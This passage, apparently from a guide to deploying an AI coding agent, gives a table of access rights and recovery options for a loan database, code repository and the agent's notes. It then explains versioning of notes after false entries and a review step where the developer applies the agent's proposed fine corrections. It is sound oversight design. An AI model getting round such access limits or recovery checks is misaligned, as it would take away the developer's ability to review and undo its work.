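| Code repository | Propose changes on a separate branch | Return to an earlier version |
| Live loan database | Read | Point-in-time recovery, which the agent's account cannot delete |
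| Developer's standing rules | Read | Earlier version of the file |
| Agent's notes | Write, with a date and source for each fact | Earlier version of the notes |

The container and the test database do not need to last, so the agent can have full control of both. Keeping old versions of the notes matters because deleting a false entry may not be enough. The agent may already have used it to write other entries, which the developer also needs to find. Restoring last week's notes removes them all, but it also removes whatever the agent has correctly learned since.

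These separations take money and time. A second database needs storage, and a reviewer has to read the proposed changes. An agent that can only read the loan records cannot correct a fine itself, but it can prepare a file with the old and new amount for each affected loan. After checking the file, the developer runs a script that applies the new amounts and keeps the old ones.
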